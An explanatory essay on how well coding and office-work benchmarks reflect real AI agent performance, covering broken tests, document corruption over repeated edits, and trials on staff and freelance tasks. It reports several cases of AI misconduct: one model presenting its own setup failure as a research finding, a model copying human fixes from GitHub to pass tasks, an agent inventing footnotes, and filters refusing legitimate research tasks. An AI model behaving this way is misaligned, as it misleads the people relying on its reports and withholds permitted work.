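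To see how far the problem went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human fix or specific details of the task's wording. Gemini did so once given only the task's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

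Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, designed SWE-Bench Pro to have longer tasks and less contamination. According to Scale Labs, the benchmark's public tasks come from projects whose licences discourage AI companies from training on the code, and other tasks come from private code. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents working with a human researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a panel of engineers, with five people reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example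 in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two.

About 30% of the tasks were broken, yet the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some of those had tests that accept incomplete work, and in others a model could guess the missing requirement. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) also reports that one leading model copied the human solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

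OpenAI had something to gain from dropping the benchmark. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on it, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. But Dan and colleagues, several of whom work at Scale AI, found even more to fix. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark. Many of the repairs only made the grading software more dependable, so 66% is not the share of marks that were wrong.

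| Main fault | Tasks repaired or discarded | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or its setup | 247 | Lowers them |
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 141 | Lowers them |
| Tests are too thin | 34 | Raises them |
| Instructions give away part of the answer | 22 | Raises them |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Lowers them |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

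On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, and even the weakest of the 11 models tested scores 87.2%.

### Errors in both directions

*SWE-ABS* used stronger tests to re-check patches from the 30 highest-scoring entries on SWE-bench Verified. Researchers wrote some of these tests to catch plausible but wrong patches they had invented. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or about 20%.

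In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models compare each task's tests with its instructions to find tests that were too strict. Both models judged the tests too strict on 23% of tasks. In one such task, the issue asks that a date form not crash when someone enters an enormous year, but the test also requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions. They then had a model loosen such tests and re-marked 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed.

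For the average entry, the stronger tests would lower the score by about 15 points and the looser ones would raise it by 7 to 12, so the two errors nearly cancel out. But someone using the agent still gets some bad patches that passed a test, and may throw away good ones that failed.

Both figures are probably too high. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that seemed fine, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed, so some of the 61% are probably bad patches that the looser tests let through. Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the *SWE-ABS* researchers had to revise or remove new tests on 53 tasks because those tests depended on details of the human fix.

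On SWE-Bench Pro, overly strict tests seem to have been a bigger problem than lenient ones. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, used an AI judge to check 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Datacurve found that the tests accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time and rejected correct work 24% of the time.

Graders for tasks other than ordinary bug-fixing also have faults. *Veritas* (2026) examined 146 tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. On 33 of them, the official grader accepted an agent that got the task only nearly right, though it rejected one that did nothing. On another 24, an agent that did nothing passed the grader's check of the final database.

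### How much of the gap grading explains

Grading explains much of the disappointment with the models METR studied. They passed the tests on a little under 60% of issues. Anyone who expected an agent to fix that share without further help was expecting nearly twice as many fixes as maintainers would have merged, even after the adjustment. Overly strict tests narrow the gap somewhat, because they fail some valid patches. If Aggarwal and Hu's estimate applied to these models, and maintainers accepted the wrongly failed patches at the same adjusted rate as the others, METR's 24-point gap would shrink to between 18 and 21 points. METR's own check suggests a smaller correction, since maintainers who reviewed failed patches for 27 issues found a valid patch for only one.

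Better tests would probably close less than half of the gap. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* rejected 20% of passing patches, while METR's maintainers rejected nearly half after the adjustment. This comparison is crude because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that even thorough tests would miss many of the faults maintainers objected to.

How much those faults matter depends on the user. If hundreds of people will work on a project for years, its maintainers have good reason to reject clumsy code. The office manager at the choral society will never read the script that merges the member list, and only needs the list to be right.

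Grading explains much less about why long work goes wrong. About 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and each starts with a written request and a clean copy of the code. The best models now pass nearly every task in the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks but the same tidy conditions. If those models still fail at an afternoon of office work, a likely reason is that the work involves misleading old files and requests that change halfway through.

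## Simulated workflows of many steps

A test that grades one finished patch doesn't measure what happens to a file that an agent edits repeatedly. A choral society's member list might go through twenty changes in a year, each starting from the result of the previous one. Researchers can simulate this by writing all the requests in advance. Grading the result is harder, because nobody has a correct version of the document after its twentieth edit to compare it with.

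### Ten round trips

Philippe Laban, Tobias Schnabel and Jennifer Neville of Microsoft released the benchmark DELEGATE-52 in April 2026. It covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. They ask a model to change a document and then reverse the change, so they can check the result against the original. Machine translation researchers similarly translate a text into another language and back to see what gets lost.

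One of the documents is an accounting ledger, and a test on it goes like this:

1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. A new session starts, in which the model has no record of the first. It receives the separate files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger.
3. A program reads the merged ledger and the original as lists of entries and compares them. Differences in spacing cost nothing, but missing or altered entries lower the score. A perfect copy scores 100.
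4. The merged ledger, including any mistakes, becomes the starting point for a different pair of instructions. After ten round trips, or 20 interactions, the test ends.

Laban explained in VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content* that the model has no information about which half of a round trip it is doing, so it can't simply undo the earlier edit. Some changes would permanently lose information. Sorting a ledger by amount, for example, destroys the original order. In such cases, the first instruction also requires the model to save the order in a separate file.

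The documents are real and contain 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or very roughly three to eight pages. Each comes with five to ten pairs of instructions and a few distractors, which are files on a related topic that the task doesn't require. The researchers ran 19 models on the 310 sets.

### Scores after 2 and 20 interactions

Across all 19 models, scores had fallen by about half after 20 interactions. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, lost about 25%. After the results drew attention, Microsoft published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which reports losses of 19% to 34% for strong models.

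Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it scores at least 98 there. That standard is demanding but reasonable for accounts, since a ledger of 500 entries could score 98 with ten wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready in 11 of the 52 fields. Python was the only field in which most models (17 of the 19) were ready.

Python is also the main language of the coding benchmarks on which models now score well. A high score on those benchmarks is a poor guide to how a model will handle recipes or earnings statements, which were among the documents that models damaged badly. In single round trips, GPT 5.2 averaged 97 on science and engineering documents and 90 on everyday ones such as calendars. It did somewhat better on repetitive, number-heavy files than on ordinary prose, though these differences were small compared with the variation between individual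 documents.

A short test would have missed most of the damage:

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 |

These six models score within six points of each other after two interactions, but the gap between the best and worst grows to 23 points after 20. GPT 5 drops from third place to last, just below the older GPT 4.1.

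Extrapolating from the early scores doesn't help either. If every round trip did the same proportional damage as the first, GPT 5 would finish at 41 and Kimi K2.5 at 39, but Kimi K2.5 finished 16 points ahead. A test of two interactions, however many documents it covered, wouldn't help someone choose between the two for a long job.

### Longer files, clutter and tools

Scores were lower on longer documents, and the gap grew as the work went on. The researchers gave GPT 5.4 the same instructions for shorter and longer versions of documents from five fields. On versions of 1,000 tokens, its score fell from 97.3 after two interactions to 91.4 after 20. On versions of 10,000 tokens, it fell from 90.1 to 59.9.

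The distractors did little harm at first. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions, but by 6.3 points after 20. For the four models that the researchers tested without distractors, the final gain ranged from about 3 to 8 points.

The final scores of four GPT models fell by an average of 6 points when they were given tools. In the main experiment, models received the documents as text and wrote out new versions. In the test with tools, a simple harness let them read, write and delete files and run Python code. The loss was 8 or 9 points for GPT 4.1 and GPT 5.1 but only about 3 for GPT 5.2 and GPT 5.4, so newer models seem to handle the tools better.

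When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score kept falling, from 72.9 after 20 interactions to 58.7 after 100. The decline slowed, but the longer test only repeated earlier instructions, which does much less harm than giving new ones, so the slowdown doesn't show that a document eventually becomes safe. In a separate comparison, GPT 5.4 scored 87 after ten round trips of the same edit and 67 after ten round trips of varied edits. A hundred different requests would probably have lowered the score further.

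### Rare failures that do most of the damage

Average scores fall smoothly, but in individual runs many round trips leave the document almost perfect before a single one ruins a large part of it. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever one round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points. These failures caused at least 80% of the loss for every model, and 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

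Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one critical failure in 38.1% of its runs. These failures lowered its average score across all runs by 19.2 points, so they must have lowered the score of each affected run by about 50 points. Smaller errors lowered scores by about 3 points per run. Most of Gemini's documents therefore stayed nearly intact, while the others lost about half their score, so an average loss of 20% or 25% poorly describes what happens to any one document.

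Stronger models also do a different kind of damage. Missing content accounted for more than two thirds of the loss with GPT-4o but only about a quarter with Claude Opus 4.6, where the rest was content that was present but wrong. Wrong content can be harder to notice, because an incorrect amount in a ledger looks like any other amount, whereas a missing section may be obvious from the document's length.

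Nobody in the experiment tried to catch such errors, so it can't support the rest of VentureBeat's headline, which calls them nearly impossible to catch. A bookkeeper who compares 20 random ledger entries with the original will almost certainly find an error if a quarter of the entries are wrong, but has only an 18% chance if one in 100 is wrong. The large failures that cause most of the damage are therefore fairly easy to catch if the bookkeeper still has the original and checks it. Someone who only reads through the new version could miss them.

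### Testing the constant failure rate

These counts also make it possible to test the constant failure rate behind Ord's half-life formula. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in 6.5% of first round trips. If the risk had stayed the same, the share of runs with at least one such failure after ten round trips would have been

1 − (1 − 0.065)^10 = 49%

The actual share was 38.1%. The rule overshoots by more for the other two leading models. It predicts 77% for Claude Opus 4.6, which actually had 49.7%, and 78% for GPT 5.4, which had 55.2%.

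For Gemini, the rule works well over the first 12 interactions, predicting 33% when the actual figure is 32.1%. Over the last eight, it predicts a rise of another 16 points, but the share rises by only 6.

Gemini can't have become more careful with practice, because every interaction starts in a new session. The cause must be in the documents, the instructions or how failures are counted. One possible cause is that runs begin to repeat edits, and repeated edits do less harm. Each document has about seven pairs of instructions on average, so most runs have started repeating edits by the eighth round trip. That fits the timing for Gemini, but it can't explain why the other two models' failure rates were already falling before then.

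Unequal difficulty probably explains some of that. It can also make a constant risk look like a falling one in METR's data. If half the documents carried a 1% risk of critical failure per round trip and the other half 12%, the average risk on the first round trip would be 6.5%, the same as Gemini's. After ten round trips, 41% of runs would have had a failure, close to the actual 38.1%.

The 10-point threshold may also contribute. Content already lost in several small losses can't be lost again in a large one, and a loss of 9 points doesn't count. But small losses made up only a minor part of the total for these models, so I expect the threshold to matter less than repetition and unequal difficulty.

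### How far the simulation resembles real work

The benchmark's score measures how well content survives editing, using tasks nobody gives an assistant in practice, such as splitting a ledger and then putting it back together. Microsoft describes the benchmark as a stress test that doesn't measure task success or user satisfaction. Still, almost any edit must at least preserve the content it isn't meant to change. For example, a treasurer who asks for accounts to be reordered needs the amounts to stay the same.

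The round trips could inflate the models' scores, because a half-finished change is easier to reverse. To check, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 steps. Models attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of the steps, but in 16.7% of all steps they attempted only part of it. The reported scores may therefore be slightly too high.

*DocOps* (2026), a benchmark that checks finished files directly, found similar damage. Agents edited PDFs, slides and spreadsheets, and a program checked specific properties of the results. The agents' changes often looked right on the edited page but left other pages out of date or in the wrong place. Some agents destroyed formulas, validation rules or bookmarks while editing. This makes it unlikely that reversing the edits is the main cause of DELEGATE-52's results.

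The scoring programs are harder to assess. Each field has its own, which the researchers built with a lot of help from Claude. They then inspected low scores and repaired programs that had rejected good documents. They also had GPT 5.4 judge how well documents had been preserved. Where the two versions were of similar length, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the official scores. The researchers conclude that a general-purpose judge misses errors that specialised programs catch. That is plausible, but faults in the programs could also explain the weak agreement.

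Programmers mostly objected to the harness. In the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, Simon Willison argued that reading a file and writing it all out again is just another round trip through the model. Modern coding agents have commands that replace or insert specific text without changing the rest. Willison acknowledged that the better models might have made such edits with Python.

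Such commands would help with small corrections, since replacing one line can't alter the other 499. They would help less with splitting a ledger, which involves every entry. A script is a better tool for that, and the models were allowed to write one. Laban told VentureBeat that models couldn't reliably write programs to handle so many kinds of file, and went back to rewriting whole files when they got stuck. Laban suggests giving them tools made for the field, such as a function that moves entries within a ledger. The experiment didn't include such tools, so it can't show how much of the damage they would prevent.

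Another reply on Hacker News pointed out that most people have never heard of a harness and use whatever their employer provides. Results from a basic setup may be quite relevant to them.

The study also has no human baseline, so its results can show that models are imperfect, but not that a human assistant would do better. People damage documents too. One commenter who had worked in the US Navy's bureaucracy recalled that corrected mistakes would reappear in later drafts because staff pasted text from their old copies.

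The study's age is probably its biggest limitation by now. The newest model it tested came out in March 2026. GPT models had improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months before that, and at the same pace they would have reached 100 in about November. This is a crude extrapolation, because progress usually slows near the top of a scale, but Laban also expects models to reach the ceiling soon. The 25% figure describes the best models of early 2026 in a basic setup, so quoting it as the error rate of today's agents would be a mistake.

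### Programs that have to keep growing

Models preserved Python files well, but a program can survive intact and still be hard to build on. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 programming problems that grow in stages. In one, an agent builds a tool that searches source code, at first only in Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then more complex search patterns, then automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific rules into every part of the program has to rewrite much of it at the second stage and again at the last.

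The agent always starts from its own earlier code, without the previous conversation. It sees a description of what the program should do but not the tests. There are 196 stages in total, and the agent solves one only if the program passes every test for that stage and all earlier ones.

None of the 15 models solved every stage of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, solved 14.8% of the stages. This figure makes the model look worse than it is, because one early mistake can fail every later stage. GPT 5.5 solved 28.1% of stages when only the tests for new features were counted. It passed the core tests, which cover behaviour that the description mentions explicitly, at 66.8% of stages. Across all models, the share of stages that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. Bad early decisions may have caused this drop, but the later stages may also be harder.

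To look at the code itself, the researchers measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions. They calculate the complexity of each function as

complexity = C × √L

where C counts the independent routes through the function and L is its number of lines. A function counts as tangled if C is above 10. In one agent's search tool, a single function had grown to 117 lines by the last stage.

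Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. The human projects also deteriorated less often and by smaller amounts. Prompts that explicitly asked for good code led agents to start with cleaner programs, but the programs decayed just as fast. These prompts also raised costs by about 12% and lowered correctness by 2.3 points.

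Newer models don't always write cleaner code. Average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5, but rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.7. METR's maintainers had preferred the Anthropic models' code to GPT-5's, so the ranking may have changed since then, or the formulas may not measure what maintainers care about.

This kind of decay can affect people who never look at code. If the office manager asks for a new feature in the member-list script every month, an agent has to work through the old code each time. In *SlopCodeBench*, the average cost of a stage more than doubled from the beginning to the end of a problem.

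### Requests that arrive in pieces

Every instruction in DELEGATE-52 is complete, and no user answers questions or complains about a draft. A user who spots a mistake early could prevent a lot of later damage. But conversation brings its own difficulties, and Laban and colleagues expect that adding it would make their results worse.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Neville and others, 2025) takes complete instructions from existing benchmarks and cuts them into pieces called shards. The first shard gives the general aim, and each later one adds a single detail. In an invented example, a user asks how long it will take to address some envelopes, then mentions that there are 240, then that two volunteers are helping, then that each can do 40 an hour. The model ends up with the same facts it would have had from a single message, so any drop in its score comes from the way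 they arrived.

Models did significantly worse when they received the details one at a time. The models tested are now more than a year and a half old, so the size of the effect matters less today than the method, which separates the effect of bad timing from that of missing information.

The method also depends on how closely the simulated user resembles a real one. A sharded instruction eventually supplies every detail, and the details never contradict each other. Real users forget to mention things and may repeat themselves or give up, which could make the model's task harder. They may also point out that an answer makes no sense, which would make it easier.

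DELEGATE-52 avoids simulating a conversation, but its requests are still guesses about what people would ask for. For the ledger, the researchers imagined what an auditor, a grant writer or a board treasurer might want, and wrote precise instructions. The office manager couldn't have written hers so precisely at the start, because she only realised that lapsed members needed a separate sheet after seeing the draft.

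## Trials on real and open-ended professional work

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch's summary of many benchmarks. Outdated models therefore can't explain the result, and poor prompting probably doesn't either, since Epoch studies AI models full-time.

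### Epoch's staff tasks

A month earlier, Epoch had published a similar test of slightly older models, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The test drew on five kinds of Epoch's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather background information themselves and use tools, as employees do. Epoch graded the results against a rubric listing what it would look for in an employee's work. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task.

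Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, averaging 65% each. Epoch's Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that they were also the top two models on the general index, with 164 and 166 points. Epoch could therefore have used the index to identify the best models for its work, but not to judge whether they were good enough to do it.

Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a human had submitted it. Work that scores 65% can be far from finished, because a single missed requirement may be enough to send it back. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would meet all ten about 1.3% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need a 93% chance on each. Real requirements overlap, so these figures are too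 pessimistic, but they show why a model can improve a lot on the rubric before anyone can stop checking its work.

The marks may also have come from the easier requirements. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models, but it set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities, and someone who read only the write-up would have had no reason to doubt it.

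Epoch asked Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and supplied many examples of its house style. The model produced a chart cluttered with far too much information, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. Models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required picking up a pattern from examples or using judgement.

Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The average no longer includes this progress. If basic charts had stayed in the test as a sixth category and scored 100%, the average would have been 71% instead of 65%. A test that keeps dropping solved tasks could show a flat score for years while the staff hand over more and more of their work.

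The employee standard is also stricter than it sounds. "Rejected or revised" includes everything from minor edits to outright rejection, and most human drafts go through some revision too. The software maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human patches that their own projects had already merged. Epoch's results show that its staff can't use the models' work unchecked, but not how often a new employee's first attempt would have met every requirement.

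### Three tasks from one job

The October test grew out of a smaller trial that Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, ran in February. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes three tasks from Ho's own work. Ho spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each, to match how a busy person would normally use the tools.

The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty adjustable settings. Claude Code had the academic paper, the original website and a description of the graphs. It quickly made a working site, and a visitor who tried a few sliders would have seen nothing wrong. But many of its predictions were far from the real model's, and it was missing a feature for comparing settings.

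For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article about how well people had forecast AI progress, using data Ho provided. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions. It also explained the forecasters' mistakes with claims the data didn't support.

The third task, which sounds the easiest, is to copy a finished article from Google Docs into Epoch's website and its newsletter platform. This is tedious and takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, struggled to select and copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text into the newsletter but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

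Ho notes that METR's time horizons for work done by looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon becomes three to seven and a half minutes. A high coding score was therefore weak evidence of whether an agent could copy footnotes.

These results are now old, and screen work in particular has improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and needed about 75 minutes. Ho expected the best models to have a horizon of about one day by the end of 2026. Ho thought the website task would take a person several days, and gave it a 10% chance of success by then. METR now puts the horizon of leading models at about a working week, so by that measure they should be able to do the website task. The difficulties with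 the article seem closer to what Epoch still saw in October, when models did worst on tasks that involved judgement.

### METR's open-ended tasks

METR's original tasks were all scored automatically, but it has also moved towards work that is harder to mark. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's capability results with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Progress is still exponential on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year.

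The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. METR estimated most of the human times in the new suite instead of measuring them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for this kind of uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times are all off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, horizons could be 2.3 times longer or shorter, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

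The trend could also be wrong if METR timed stronger professionals on the harder tasks. They would finish faster than typical professionals, so METR would underestimate the length of the longest tasks, and recent growth would be even faster than it estimates. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

The results on open-ended tasks were less impressive. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. Every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar". Its designs could reach that level and still not be useful if the bar is lower than what METR would need to adopt a design.

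In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had included a test of this kind when it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September, before the model's release. Over ten business days, METR ran five tasks that tested quite different research skills. One was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, where training time gives a clear result. Another used a collection of rated arguments to test conceptual reasoning. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text and took no payment.

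Training methods probably explain part of the difference between the two kinds of task. AI companies improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens the behavior that earned rewards. For code and mathematics, a program can check each attempt within seconds. The results of choosing a research direction may take months to appear, and researchers may still disagree about whether the choice was good. Companies therefore have fewer and less reliable rewards for training models to make such choices.

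It also leaves evaluators with less to measure. METR has only a few judgement tasks, and its staff score the most relevant one according to their own opinion. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The evidence supports a gap between checkable and open-ended work in late 2026, but it isn't enough to establish how fast that gap is closing.

OpenAI also found that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations from METR's chart. However, staff may have given the newer models harder tasks.

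### Freelance projects and professional exams

Epoch and METR mostly test research work at organisations focused on AI. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, covers a much wider range of jobs. It uses 240 paid projects from freelance platforms such as Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, video editing, game development and jewellery design. Evaluators compare an agent's work with a professional's and judge whether a client would pay for the agent's version.

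When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. By June 2026, the leader, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Cowork product, completed 4.17%, according to Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026). The article describes this as barely any movement.

The scores correspond to six and ten successful projects, an increase of two thirds, but with so few successes, luck could easily shift the count by about three. The index can't yet show whether progress is slow or quite fast from a very low base. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February and several stronger models have followed, so 4.17% is not a good estimate of what agents can do in December.

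According to figures from the index that a reader quoted under Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6% of failures involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed deliverables. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who leads security and policy research at Scale AI and worked on the index, gives the example of a window design that looks beautiful but has the wrong dimensions. Agents did much better on logos and similar images, which don't have to match exact dimensions and on which opinions differ. Evaluators sometimes preferred the agents' images to the human versions.

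Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from the Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, has an even stricter marking rule. An agent passes only if it delivers everything and gets it all right, with no partial credit. The researchers collected 1,490 assignments from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries. Each assignment, such as a legal filing, a financial model or the design of a manufactured part, would take a person hours to weeks.

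PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports a top score of 26.2%, for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness. On the hardest assignments, which are long and involve many steps, Codex passed 8.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed none, and the average for all systems was 2.6%.

In one setup, agents used 763 million tokens at a cost of $630 and had a pass rate of only 2.9%. The researchers conclude that spending more doesn't reliably help. One expensive setup is weak evidence for that, because that setup may have been inefficient, but it does show that running an agent for a long time doesn't guarantee success.

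### How low scores come about

Low scores on these tests don't directly measure how much of the economy's work AI can't do, because the people who build a benchmark choose the tasks and have good reasons to choose hard ones. For example, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) says that making a finance or cybersecurity task that leading models solve less than 20% of the time requires real expertise, because the task has to be hard for the right reasons.

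GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, built it with 14 companies that specialise in supplying such tasks. In early November the best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. If the tasks were picked because models fail them, the low scores don't show what share of ordinary legal work the models could do.

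Safety filters also lowered the totals. Some models sometimes refuse tasks in biology, cybersecurity or alignment research because a filter classes them as dangerous. These refusals count as failures, which is fair for a customer who needed the work, but they don't show that the models couldn't do the tasks.

Even so, scores in different fields help show how uneven the models are. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), published three weeks later, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found that it did poorly at software engineering. A buyer who went by the overall ranking could choose the wrong model for a team of programmers.

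### GDPval's more favourable results

Results on OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, seem to contradict these findings. GDPval also uses realistic tasks from many occupations, and hundreds of experts helped build it, yet GPT-5.2 had reached parity with human professionals on it by early 2026. Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.6 had probably done better still.

The main reason is how GDPval defines success. Professionals from the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. A model can win with work that contains an error if the human's work contains a worse one.

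Suppose a model and an expert each get everything right on 30% of assignments, and their work is equally good on average. GDPval would show them at parity, while under Berkeley's rule both would score 30%. The same performance would produce two results that look very different.

| Test | Tasks | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Work from many occupations | Experts prefer it to a professional's work, or call a tie | Parity with professionals by early 2026 |
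| Epoch's October test | Five kinds of Epoch's own work | Meets every item on the rubric | 65% of items on average |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 assignments from 55 industries | Complete and correct, no partial credit | 26.2% (reported July 2026) |
| GDPx | 206 difficult tasks in 11 fields | Depends on the field | 12% (early November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | A client would pay for it | 4.17% (June 2026) |

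The tasks also differ in how much context they provide. A GDPval task comes with a written request and the files it refers to, and the model submits one finished product. Kan and colleagues consider GDPval badly out of date because OpenAI designed it before agents were in common use. Epoch's tasks require a model to find out what it needs to know, including what Epoch's charts should look like, which an employee learns over months.

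Task length probably explains less than one might think. GDPval's tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. Berkeley's tasks take from hours to weeks, and agents did much worse on the hardest ones, but those also required every one of many parts to be right.

Epoch AI argues that GDPval falls short as an early sign of automation, because models matched the experts while AI's effect on the economy stayed small. That isn't strong evidence against the test, since companies can take years to reorganise their work around even a very good tool. Epoch's own experience is a better argument. In February, Ho found the output of similarly advanced models unusable on three ordinary tasks.

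Which of these numbers is more useful depends on what will happen to the work. A comparison with another expert's draft is a reasonable guide if an expert will review and edit the work anyway, but Berkeley's rule is a better one if nobody will check it before it reaches a customer.

### One handover, no corrections

In nearly all these tests, the agent receives an assignment and submits the result without anyone looking at a draft or answering questions along the way. Freelancers, by contrast, send sketches to their clients. The office manager at the choral society looked at the first version of her member list and asked for changes. Under Berkeley's rule, one missing member would fail the whole list, although she could fix it in a minute if she noticed.

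This makes it hard to judge how useful the failed work was. In an invented example, a report takes someone four hours to write alone, and an agent's draft takes half an hour to check. Repairing a salvageable draft takes another hour; otherwise the person starts again and spends the full four hours. The agent saves time on average as long as more than one draft in six is salvageable, even if none is ready to send, so an agent could be worth using despite scoring zero on every test in the table.

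Sehwag recommends that kind of use and suggests that an agent might cut a 30-minute job to ten minutes if a person reviews the result. That figure is an illustration, and the index doesn't measure time saved.

Correcting a draft can also be a waste of time. The article was the only one of Ho's three tasks that included feedback. Ho gave Claude about forty comments over two rounds, each a sentence or two long. Claude added the missing graphs and links, but new problems appeared, such as labels in the wrong part of a graph, and many inaccuracies remained. Ho decided it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch.

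## Controlled experiments with people working alongside AI

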